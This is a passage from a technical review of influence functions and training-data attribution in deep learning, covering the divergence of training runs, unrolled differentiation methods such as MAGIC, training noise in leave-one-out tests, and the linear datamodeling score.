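The requirement that the loss be convex in the network's output is mild, but whether a loss meets it depends on what one counts as the output. Suppose a network converts a logit into a probability p, and the loss is the squared difference between p and a label of 1. The loss is convex in p, but not in the logit, where its curvature is negative when p is below one third. An analyst can therefore use the PBRF only by treating the probability, rather than the logit, as the output. Even when a loss is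 convex under both choices, they can give different Bregman terms and Gauss-Newton matrices, and so different targets for the same network.

The objection is stronger as a claim that the PBRF explains only some estimates. The derivation applies to estimates that use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, whereas Basu and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian. Bae and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison using the ordinary Hessian in four fully connected networks, and the average Spearman correlation with the PBRF fell from 0.92 to 0.81. The PBRF still described these estimates fairly well, but the networks were small. In a large network, the ordinary Hessian's most negative eigenvalues could make the two kinds of estimate differ much more.

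Schioppa and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible where the convexity assumption holds. In their own account, the linearization error comes from the growing distance between two training runs whose losses differ slightly. The PBRF limits that distance because both of its penalties pull the network back toward its starting point, whereas ordinary retraining has no such penalties.

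## Divergence of training runs after a small change to the data

If a tiny change to the data can lead training to very different parameters, an estimate based on a derivative can't predict the result, however accurate its curvature matrix is. Schioppa and colleagues argue that this divergence is the main limit on influence functions, and that problems with most of the other assumptions can be fixed.

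Their first theorem does not assume convexity, and it also applies when training stops before it converges. Suppose training stops at a point where the Hessian is invertible and the gradient of the training loss is g. For every small enough ε, the altered loss has the same gradient g at exactly one nearby point, and the undamped influence formula gives that point to first order in ε. If the original point is a strict local minimum of the training loss, the new point is a strict local minimum of the altered loss.

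If training on the numbers 0, 0, 0, 4 stops at θ = 0.6 and the 4 is then removed, this point is θ = −0.53, which is also the undamped PBRF solution. Ordinary retraining goes to θ = 0.

### The derivative of a training run

Unrolled differentiation, which SOURCE approximates, differentiates through the training run itself. When training uses batches, the recursion for sₜ, the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε after t steps, is

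sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − ηₜHₜsₜ + ηₜbₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate, Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and bₜ is the gradient of the loss on z, scaled to its share of the batch. If z is not in the batch, bₜ is zero. Since s₀ = 0, adding up the steps gives the second theorem of Schioppa and colleagues:

s_T = Σₜ ηₜbₜ − Σₜ ηₜHₜsₜ.

TracIn's derivation contains only the first sum, which adds up the changes to the network from leaving out z as if each change stayed the same size for the rest of training. The second sum accounts for how later training alters those changes. For example, if z is left out at only one step, the first sum has a single term, which is the same whether the rest of training lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

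The table shows how far apart two runs move along one direction if the altered loss adds 0.001 to the gradient in that direction at every step and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Steps | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0 | Curvature −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 138 |

An additive method gives the value in the middle column in all three cases. It overstates the effect in a valley, because training keeps pulling the two runs back together, and understates it on a ridge by a factor of more than a thousand after 100 steps.

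### How fast two runs can separate

The third theorem limits the distance between the two runs. Let dₜ be that distance after t steps. In one step it can grow by at most the learning rate times the difference between the two gradients. Part of this difference comes from the altered loss, and the theorem assumes that this part is at most Cε for some constant C. The rest arises because the runs are now at different points. If gradients change by at most A per unit of distance, this part is at most A·dₜ. So

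dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηA) dₜ + ηCε.

With ηA = 0.1 and ηCε = 0.001, the limits are 0.001, 0.0021, 0.0033 and so on, up to 138 after 100 steps, exactly as in the last column of the table. Schioppa and colleagues simplify the result to

d_T ≤ Cε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The simplification gives away a lot. For the same 100 steps it allows a distance of about 49 million.

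The paper itself calls the bound pessimistic. The constant A measures how large the curvature can be but not its sign, so the bound treats a steep valley as if it were a steep ridge. For the valley in the table, the actual distance never exceeds 0.01.

They conclude that as S grows, the distance stops being proportional to ε and the first-order expansion breaks down. The bound alone doesn't establish this, because for any fixed number of steps it is still proportional to ε, as is every entry in the table, including the 138. On a ridge with constant curvature, for example, two runs separate exponentially, yet the derivative predicts their distance exactly.

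Influence function estimates become unreliable when the runs are far enough apart for the curvature to differ between them. For example, the loss ¼θ⁴ − ½θ² has a local maximum at θ = 0 and minima at −1 and 1. A run that starts exactly at 0 stays there, while a run that starts at 0 and gets a single push of 0.001 moves toward the minimum at 1.

| Steps | Distance predicted by the derivative | Actual distance |
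|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 75 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 1.00 |

After 100 steps, a push of 0.002 would also have led to a distance of 1, and a push of −0.001 would have led to the other minimum, so only the sign of the push still matters. The danger of exponential growth is that it makes tiny changes too large to predict accurately from a slope.

### Influence that fades

Schioppa and colleagues looked for this divergence in a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment and a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. From an intermediate checkpoint, they continued training with extra weight ε on 16 training examples. They fixed the batch order and all other randomness, so that any difference between runs came from the extra weight.

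In both networks, the distance between the altered and unaltered runs grew roughly exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At BERT's listed learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps. The growth rate depended on ε, which is a sign of nonlinearity, because runs that responded in proportion to ε would all separate at the same exponential rate.

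They then tested whether influence scores could predict changes in loss. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and continued training from a checkpoint, reducing the weight of one training example by 0.01 in each run. At every step, they compared the 512 changes in test loss with the scores from the checkpoint. They repeated this nine times with different examples.

For BERT, the Pearson correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. A later checkpoint gave the same pattern, and using three checkpoints for TracIn didn't help. For the ResNet, the correlation was never high. With TracIn, it peaked at about 0.3 and then declined more slowly than it did for BERT. The optimizer may explain part of the difference in speed, because BERT's correlation also fell more slowly when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which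 adapts the step size for each parameter.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions should not be judged by full retraining. The experiment supports this for scores calculated at a single checkpoint and for changes of this size, but the change was large. If the batch loss is an average, as is usual, subtracting a weight of 0.01 at every step removes 500 times the weight that one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images has in the training loss. The effect of actually deleting one image might stay predictable for longer.

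The scores also came from the start of the period they were supposed to predict, so they could not reflect the batches that came afterward. A correlation could therefore fall to zero even if the loss still responded linearly, because the slope after 1,000 steps is different from the slope after ten. The fading correlation shows that scores become less accurate over time, but it doesn't rule out that a different slope would have predicted the loss.

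A few steps can be enough for some purposes, such as correcting a wrong prediction. Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabeled them with the right answer for the query, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabeling random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. Training on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, with their labels unchanged, also corrected far more errors than this baseline. For the ResNet, relabeling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2 percent over the random baseline and took 6 percent fewer steps. Training on the opposing examples failed because only 54 percent of them had the right label for the query. The scores were thus more useful for correcting errors when they predicted the short-term effects of training more accurately.

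### When a small change matters most

An example removed from the dataset is missing from the first epoch onward, and networks are most sensitive to small changes at the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on identical batches and slightly changed the weights of one copy at a chosen moment. They measured the barrier between the finished networks, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line from one set of parameters to the other. A barrier means that the two runs ended in different basins of the loss.

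For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialization produced a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5 percent of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a perturbation of about a tenth of the network's initial scale produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the barriers, so the networks probably differed in the functions they had learned, not just in the order of their neurons.

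A wider and shallower network, larger batches and a longer warm-up (a period in which the learning rate rises gradually) all made training more stable, but combining the wider network with a longer warm-up did not eliminate the barriers at initialization. Adam and weight decay made training less stable, which casts some doubt on the idea that weight decay generally makes deletions easier to predict. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was usually far more stable than training from scratch, though for BERT more pretraining sometimes reduced stability.

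Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in the distance between parameters, which seems to contradict Schioppa and colleagues, but the two groups measured growth against different variables. Kwok and colleagues plotted distance over training time in runs whose learning rate declined, so growth that is exponential in the summed learning rate would not look exponential in their plots. They also made only one perturbation, whereas Schioppa and colleagues altered the loss at every step.

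The plots also show that perturbations of different sizes gave almost the same curves, which matters more for influence estimates. A first-order estimate requires a perturbation ten times as large to have ten times the effect. In the runs where this fails, the derivative exists but is of no use.

### Differentiating the whole run

Exact derivatives can predict the results of retraining very well under the right conditions. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) study what they call single-model attribution, where the goal is to predict how a particular network would have turned out with different training data. They fix the initialization, the batch order and every other source of randomness, so the weights on the training examples fully determine the final network.

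MAGIC computes the derivative backward, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At the last training step, it calculates how much each example in the batch affected that loss through the step and adds the result to the example's score. It then converts the gradient with respect to the parameters after the step into a gradient with respect to the parameters before it, and repeats the process for the previous step. When it reaches the start of the run, it has a score for every training example.

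The recursion for sₜ runs forward and gives one training example's effect on all queries. The backward pass gives the effects of all training examples on one query, so it takes far less computation to rank a training set.

Differentiating backward through training takes a lot of memory because it requires the network's state at every step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that stores only a few states and retrains from them to recover the rest. It divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and divides a segment again when it needs the states inside. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, REPLAY needs roughly 40 saved states instead of 10,000, but about five times the computation of training.

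Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing a random 1 percent of the training data, retraining with the same randomness, and comparing predicted and actual losses over many such subsets. The rank correlation between the two (LDS) was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also close in size to the actual losses, which a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, as expected when a straight line approximates a curve.

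These results contradict the claim that first-order estimates cannot predict full retraining. They don't show that the usual influence function, which uses only the final parameters, can predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom don't try to predict what a newly initialized network would do, which was the aim of most earlier tests, but they suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs for that purpose.

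For each query, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation when there are many queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of the queries' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their scores. If the queries are similar, a few well-chosen sums contain much of the information in the separate scores. Their method also needs a forward pass for each backward pass, to measure how much of each query's scores the sums have captured.

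### Smooth training

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth, and that no method that adds up scores for individual examples can work well for those procedures.

Engstrom and colleagues devised a way to measure the smoothness of training with three runs. They change the training setup slightly in some direction, then by twice as much, and check whether each parameter keeps moving the same way. By this measure, standard ways of training a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 were not smooth, and derivatives through standard training were often infinite. Training became smoother with a wider network, a smaller output scale, and batch normalization (which rescales activations within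 each batch) before each nonlinear unit instead of after it. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

The ResNet-9 in the MAGIC experiments was modified to use batches of 1,000 images, scale its final layer by 0.04, and pool activations with a smooth function instead of a maximum. The two language models in the study started from pretrained parameters. For Gemma-2B, training changed only a small set of added weights, and an extra constant in the Adam update kept the derivatives from growing too large.

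A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initialization. This fits what Kwok and colleagues found, since it skips the period when a change to a single weight can alter where training ends up. However, the scores can't account for the data used in those steps.

So the high scores hold for training procedures that their developers made predictable or that began in a stable region. Retraining with a smoother procedure doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing network trained in the usual way, because the accurate scores would be for a different network.

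### How long a derivative remains useful

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent at every step of the backward pass. Over 30,518 steps, this growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, while single-precision numbers overflow at about 10³⁸. Almost 45 percent of the scores were not finite numbers.

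Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass made all the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retrained subsets each, neither differs significantly from zero.

Attribution worked much better over shorter stretches of training. The researchers continued training from a checkpoint on new data and attributed only those steps. In a model with 152 million parameters, four windows of 100 steps had a median LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, windows of 100 steps had values from 0.57 to 0.94, but the LDS fell to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400. At the growth rate measured over the full run, 400 steps would enlarge the derivative only five- to sevenfold, so an exact derivative can become useless long before it overflows.

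Lee and colleagues also scored the data with a dot product of gradients at the start of six of these windows. The dot product's LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retraining runs. The loss in these windows responded predictably to changes in the data, but the scores from the starting checkpoint did not capture that response. Stale scores could therefore explain part of the fading in BERT and the ResNet. However, the dot product ignores curvature, and an estimate from the same checkpoint that accounted for it might have done better.

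Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how the error builds up. They removed an example from a single training step, left all later steps unchanged, and compared the final effect with an unrolled estimate. They trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Existing unrolled estimates assume plain gradient descent, so they derived a new formula for AdamW. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

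| Network and data | AdamW formula, highest rate | AdamW formula, lowest rate | Gradient descent formula, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

(WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Alpaca is a set of instructions with responses.)

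On MNIST, they also found that the estimates were almost perfect for examples removed near the end of training and got worse the more steps remained. In their analysis, each step adds an error proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the perturbation's size, and later steps carry that error forward. This agrees with the double-well example. A perturbation adds little error while it is small, but one that grows tenfold adds a hundred times as much error per step.

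With the same number of steps, a lower learning rate also trains the networks less, so part of the improvement may come from their weights having moved less.

The gap between the two formulas suggests another reason for Schioppa and colleagues' results on BERT, since they trained it with Adam. When they corrected the gradients for the optimizer's scaling, the predictions got worse, but their correction, unlike the formula of Deng and colleagues, did not follow the optimizer's state from step to step.

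### The limit of very long training

If derivatives become less useful over longer runs, it may seem that nothing good can come of letting training go on forever. Yet Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that in this limit the derivative of a training run settles down, and that it approaches the influence function. They consider gradient descent with randomly drawn batches and make six assumptions:

1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the removed example's loss are bounded, and neither changes too abruptly.
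2. The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, as with a rate of 1/t at step t.
3. The parameters and the derivative sₜ stay bounded throughout training.
4. At a minimum, the gradient of the removed example has no component in perfectly flat directions.
5. The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima stay clear of zero.
6. From any point close enough to the minima, steepest descent in infinitely small steps settles quickly.

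If the run converges to a local minimum, sₜ then approaches

H⁺∇L(z, θ) + a part in the flat directions,

where H⁺ inverts the Hessian in curved directions and ignores flat ones. The first part is the influence function, which depends only on the curvature and gradient at the minimum. The second part still depends on the path that training took, because later training doesn't erase early pushes in flat directions. In generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, this second part is zero. If training instead converges to a saddle point, they expect the derivative to diverge.

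This theorem doesn't require a convex loss, so it justifies influence functions in deep learning better than the original derivation does. But its third assumption rules out the growth that worries Schioppa and colleagues. Their bound is compatible with the theorem because it allows for ridges everywhere, while the theorem covers only runs that have left them. The fifth assumption is also hard to reconcile with trained networks, whose Hessian eigenvalues cluster near zero.

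Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They used unrolled differentiation and influence functions to predict the effects of changing the data, and the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 90 percent late in training. The correlation was higher with smaller learning rates. The gradient of the network's output on the queries had almost no component in flat directions, so the part that influence functions leave out hardly affected these predictions.

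The 90 percent figure measures agreement between two first-order estimates, not agreement with retraining, and the estimates can both be wrong. For example, on the earlier loss with minima at −1 and 1, a run that starts at θ = 0.001 ends at 1. An infinitesimal change to the starting point does not affect where the run ends, so the derivative of the endpoint with respect to the starting point approaches zero as training continues. Shifting the starting point by −0.002 makes the run end at −1 instead, a change of −2 that the first-order estimate misses even though the derivative has converged to the correct value.

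The same can happen without any ridge. We can see this in the earlier model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where only example B involves θ₂. If training starts at zero with a learning rate of 0.5, we can compare how much θ₂ actually changes when B is left out with the change estimated from the exact derivative.

| Training steps | True change in θ₂ | Estimate from unrolled differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
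| 4 | −0.68 | −0.42 |
| 20 | −1.00 | −0.02 |

The estimate is exact after one step. After 20 steps the model has memorized B, and giving B slightly less weight would only have made the model learn it a little more slowly, but removing B would have kept θ₂ at zero. The loss is convex and training has no randomness, so a better solver, smoother training or a fixed batch order would not correct the estimate. MAGIC can have high average scores despite such errors because few examples in a large dataset contain information that the other examples lack. Its ResNet-9 also trained for only 12 epochs, which leaves less time for memorized examples to lose their estimated influence.

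## Training noise in leave-one-out results

MAGIC predicted the results of retraining well when every run used the same initialization and batch order. Retraining usually changes both, which changes the query's loss even if the training data stay the same. A single retraining without an example therefore measures the effect of the removal plus a random difference between two runs. If the random difference is much larger than the effect, even perfect estimates will correlate poorly with the measurements.

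### The expected leave-one-out effect

The obvious remedy is to average over many runs. Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed this when they averaged scores over 20 networks. In their 2024 paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues credit them with the idea and write it as a formula for retraining. Let ξ stand for all the random choices in a training run, θ(ξ) for the parameters after training on the full data, and θ₋z(ξ) for the parameters after training without z. The expected leave-one-out effect is

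E[L(q, θ₋z(ξ))] − E[L(q, θ(ξ))],

where E is the average over ξ. This definition still works when a network has many optima, because it refers to the whole training procedure instead of a unique minimum. A different learning rate or number of epochs can give a different effect.

The drawback is the number of runs. Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing z raises it by 0.002 on average. With R runs on the full data and R independent runs without z, the standard error of the difference is

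0.05 × √(2/R).

For the effect to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error has to be 0.001, so R = 2 × (0.05/0.001)² = 5,000. The 5,000 runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but testing 40 examples still takes 205,000 runs. That is only enough to show that an effect of this size exists. Distinguishing two examples whose effects differ by 0.0005 would take 80,000 runs without each example.

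Training noise becomes a bigger problem for leave-one-out results as datasets grow. Epifano and colleagues point out that removing one example changes its weight by 1/n, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. If the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the noise stays the same, ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many runs to detect the effect.

### Pairing the runs

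Fewer runs are enough if each run without z uses the same random seed, and so the same initialization and batch order, as a run on the full data. Some of the luck in the two runs is then shared and cancels in the difference. If the losses in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is

5,000 × (1 − ρ).

If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.99, 50 pairs estimate the effect as precisely as 5,000 independent runs per condition. Pairing does not change the expected effect, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

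Using the same seeds for every removed example also makes the examples easier to rank. The table shows the highest Pearson correlation that perfect estimates could reach if the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 0.002 and each run has noise of 0.05.

| Runs per removed example | Independent seeds | Shared seeds, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
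| 500 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Pairing fails when training amplifies small changes. In the ResNet-20 that Kwok and colleagues studied, changing a single weight at initialization could send training into a different basin of the loss. If removing an image does the same, the two runs in a pair may differ almost as much as two independent runs. Pairing can also fail if a program reshuffles the shortened dataset with the old seed, because this can put every example in a different batch and leave the two runs sharing only their initialization.

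Pairing also can't help when the effect itself depends on the seed. If removing z raises the loss by 0.01 for some seeds and lowers it by 0.008 for others, estimating the average effect takes many pairs, even if each pair measures its own effect exactly. The effects may have varied this way in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment. They retrained each network from its own initialization, yet the effects in two networks were almost uncorrelated.

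### Repeating the test

Epifano and colleagues suspected that Basu and colleagues had repeated their experiments too few times. They ran the Iris tests 50 times and found that neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the lack of statistical tests in the original study.

But they also changed the experiment by removing the 40 flowers with the highest training loss instead of those with the highest influence, and by computing influence from the last layer only. After each removal, they retrained only that layer, which amounts to logistic regression however deep the network is. The test could therefore hardly have detected errors that arise in earlier layers, so it is weaker evidence against the claim that depth causes poor estimates than one would expect from its 50 repetitions.

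Repeating the training removes the noise only if one averages each example's effect over the runs before calculating the correlation. If one instead calculates a correlation in each run and averages the correlations, the noise still lowers the result. Suppose noise limits the correlation in a single run to 0.04. Fifty runs will give values scattered around 0.04, and their average will be a precise estimate of a number that is too low. For the same reason, noise could have lowered the correlations that Basu and colleagues found for their small network and LeNet on MNIST, even though those correlations varied little between initializations.

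Epifano and colleagues conclude that the flawed validation gives no evidence that explanations based on influence functions are inaccurate. It gives no evidence that they are accurate either. The authors acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where or why the validation fails.

### Attribution over a distribution of networks

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) argue in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that researchers should report how much a leave-one-out effect varies as well as its average. They treat each trained network as a draw from a distribution, so the effect is a random variable with a mean and a variance.

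They used datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images: 150 training images of three MNIST digits, and 500 training images from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network ten times with all the images and ten times without each image, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. They then tested whether removing each training image had a statistically significant effect on each test image. The table gives the average p-values. Lower values mean the effect is easier to distinguish from training noise.

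| Data | What varied between runs | Retraining | Influence function | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

(An appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for retraining on CIFAR-10 with different batch orders.)

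Initialization caused more of the noise than batch order did. With a fixed initialization, removing almost any of the 150 MNIST images had a consistent effect on almost every test image. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on all 60,000 MNIST images and tested a sample of 1,000 pairs, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.761. They call Grad-Cos overconfident because its scores are stable even where the effects it should predict are unstable.

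The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. If removing an image had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, but two of the averages for retraining on CIFAR-10, including those in the appendix, are higher. One possible reason is that the researchers trained with and without each image from the same initializations, but their variance formula compares every run with every other run, so it doesn't account for the noise that cancels within pairs.

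Noise varied a lot between pairs of images, and some pairs had clear effects in every experiment with a convolutional network. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. If noise were the main reason influence estimates disagree with retraining, the two should agree well on these pairs. The correlation between average estimates and average effects was higher for these pairs but still weak.

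The check isn't decisive, because many of the 135,000 pairs will pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, and averaging over ten initializations still leaves considerable noise. But the influence estimates correlated much better with the effect of taking one extra training step on an image. This suggests that they capture something about the trained network that differs from the effect of removing an image before training.

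The recommendation is also hard to follow without retraining. The influence estimates identified fairly well which pairs had the most variable effects, but not which pairs had effects that could be distinguished from the noise.

*f-INE* instead includes training randomness in its definition of influence, and estimates that influence from a single training run. The method identified poisoned training examples that steered the opinions in responses from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Finding poisoned examples is easier than predicting the average effect of removing an ordinary example.

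### Hundreds of seeds on a small network

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also treat training runs as draws from a distribution, and they argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than invalid. Removing one example changes the distribution only slightly, so detecting the change takes many runs.

Researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on the UCI Concrete dataset for 580 steps. They removed single training examples and compared the network's predicted and actual outputs for one query. The correlation was close to zero with single runs, but it rose toward 90 percent as the predicted and actual outputs were each averaged over more seeds, up to hundreds, before being correlated. The full and retrained networks used independent seeds, so the result does not depend on pairing seeds between them.

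This result is the clearest evidence that a correlation near zero can come entirely from noise, because the two ends of the curve differed only in the number of seeds, not in the method or the data. It also shows that first-order estimates can predict the average effect of removing an example, at least in a network with about 34,000 parameters and a short training run.

However, the estimates came from exact unrolled differentiation, not from influence functions. In the experiment described earlier, the same researchers found a correlation of about 0.9 between the two methods on the concrete data. If both figures applied to the same network and removals, the correlation between influence functions and retraining could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. In a large network that has not converged, influence functions and unrolled differentiation may agree much less.

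### 2,550 runs of GPT-2

Li and colleagues ran a larger test of influence estimates in 2026 to evaluate LoRIF, their method for compressing gradients. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 text sequences from WikiText-103 and chose 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models each missing one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

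The researchers used the same initialization and batches in all the runs for a given seed, except that the batch with the removed sequence had seven sequences instead of eight. Later batches did not shift to fill the gap. They also switched off dropout (which randomly disables units during training) and used deterministic algorithms. They averaged both the measured effects and the influence scores over the 50 seeds, then calculated the Spearman correlation across the 50 removed sequences for each of 487 queries.

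The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95 percent interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). LoGRA is an earlier method that stores larger projected gradients, without LoRIF's extra compression. The intervals account for the choice of queries but not the choice of removed sequences. Every query used the same 50 sequences, and a different 50 could shift both means beyond these intervals.

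Even so, this result is much better than those of most earlier single-removal tests on large networks. Li and colleagues chose the sequences before computing any scores, so the selection did not favor examples with high estimates. The correlation is well above zero in a model with several times as many parameters as ResNet-50. Influence estimates are therefore informative about the average effects of single examples in a network of this size, at least over a run of 384 steps.

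The less repeatable the measured averages are, the more of the remaining disagreement comes from noise. If the effects from a second set of 50 seeds had a correlation of 0.8 with those from the first, the estimates' correlation with the true expected effects would be about 0.44. If the two sets had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.56. The estimates could correlate perfectly with the true effects only if the correlation between the two sets were as low as 0.16, which would be surprising after such careful pairing but is possible if the effects vary greatly between seeds.

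One could settle this with the existing runs by averaging the effects over 25 of the seeds, averaging them over the other 25, and correlating the two sets of averages. Tests that remove subsets of the data can correct for noise in a similar way.

Noise can't explain the difference between the two methods, because Li and colleagues judged both against the same measurements. Some of the error probably comes from compressing the gradients. In a separate test that removed random halves of a larger training set, EK-FAC, which uses the full gradients, had an LDS of 0.39, compared with 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.31 for LoGRA.

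### How much noise could explain the original results

In the MNIST tests by Basu and colleagues, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for the small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50. If the estimates were equally good in both networks and only the noise increased, the added noise in ResNet-50 would need about 15 times the variance of the effects measured in the small network, relative to the size of the effects. This calculation treats the figures as Pearson correlations. That much noise is plausible, because Vary and colleagues found more noise than signal even when they removed whole subsets, and the ImageNet control run also showed large unrelated changes.

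The original correlations can't establish whether influence functions get worse in larger networks, because training noise and poor estimates would produce the same numbers. Bae and colleagues report two results that one would expect from noise. The LDS fell sharply when each training subset was missing only one example, and retraining more times on each subset raised it for influence functions, TRAK and SOURCE.

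Averaging over runs cannot fix errors that occur in every run, such as the near-zero estimates for memorized examples. Such errors could partly explain the weak agreement on Nguyen and colleagues' low-noise pairs and the score of 0.40 on GPT-2. Noise is the best explanation for near-zero correlations in single runs, but the evidence does not show that it explains the whole gap between influence estimates and retraining.

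### Does an average explain one network?

A developer choosing data for the next model should want the expected effect, because nobody knows in advance how the random choices in its training run will turn out. Someone investigating why a deployed network made a particular mistake needs the effect in that network, because an example may have mattered with its initialization and batch order but not with most others.

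Nguyen and colleagues mention that one can treat the trained network as fixed and only the retrained networks as random. This changes the size of the effects but not their order. If the network's loss on the query is 0.05 below average, the effect of removing any example rises by 0.05. The ranking is still the average ranking, so it contains no information specific to this network.

Measuring an example's effect on one particular network requires retraining without it from the same seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do to test MAGIC. If training is deterministic, a single run then gives an exact answer. But even with the same seed, researchers can either leave a gap in the batch, as Li and colleagues do, or fill it with another example. The choice hardly matters when training is stable, but when training is unstable it could change the query's loss by more than the removal itself does, in which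 case the example's contribution would have no single value.

An average can also hide an example's importance. If removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the expected effect is zero, even though the removal changes the loss in every run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues built a small regression task with a milder version of this problem. Removing one training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between networks.

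The researchers also ranked random subsets of real training data twice, by how much removing each one changed the average output and by how much it changed the variance between runs. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8 percent of their subsets on the concrete data and 11 percent on MNIST, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20 percent.

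Li and colleagues' runs could also show whether influence scores capture effects specific to the network they were computed from. For each seed, one could correlate the full-data model's scores with the effects measured under the same seed and with those measured under other seeds. If the same-seed correlation were clearly higher, the scores would contain information about that particular network, and averaging them over seeds would lose it.

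## Removing groups of examples instead of one

Measuring the effect of one example can take thousands of training runs, so researchers now usually remove many examples at once. If the effects of single examples on a query add up, leaving out a random half of n examples has a total effect with about n/4 times the variance of a single effect. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is 12,500 times the variance, while the training noise stays about the same. The reasoning also applies to reinforcement learning. *RL-IF* (2026) traces the behavior of agents to records of their past actions, and finds that removing one record often hardly changes the agent, while retraining results vary a lot by chance.

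### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which the developers of TRAK introduced in 2023. In their 2024 paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues compute it in these steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, typically half the dataset each.
2. Train R networks on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
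3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it leaves out. The sum predicts how much the query's loss will rise.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured results over the M subsets.
5. Repeat this for many queries and average the correlations.

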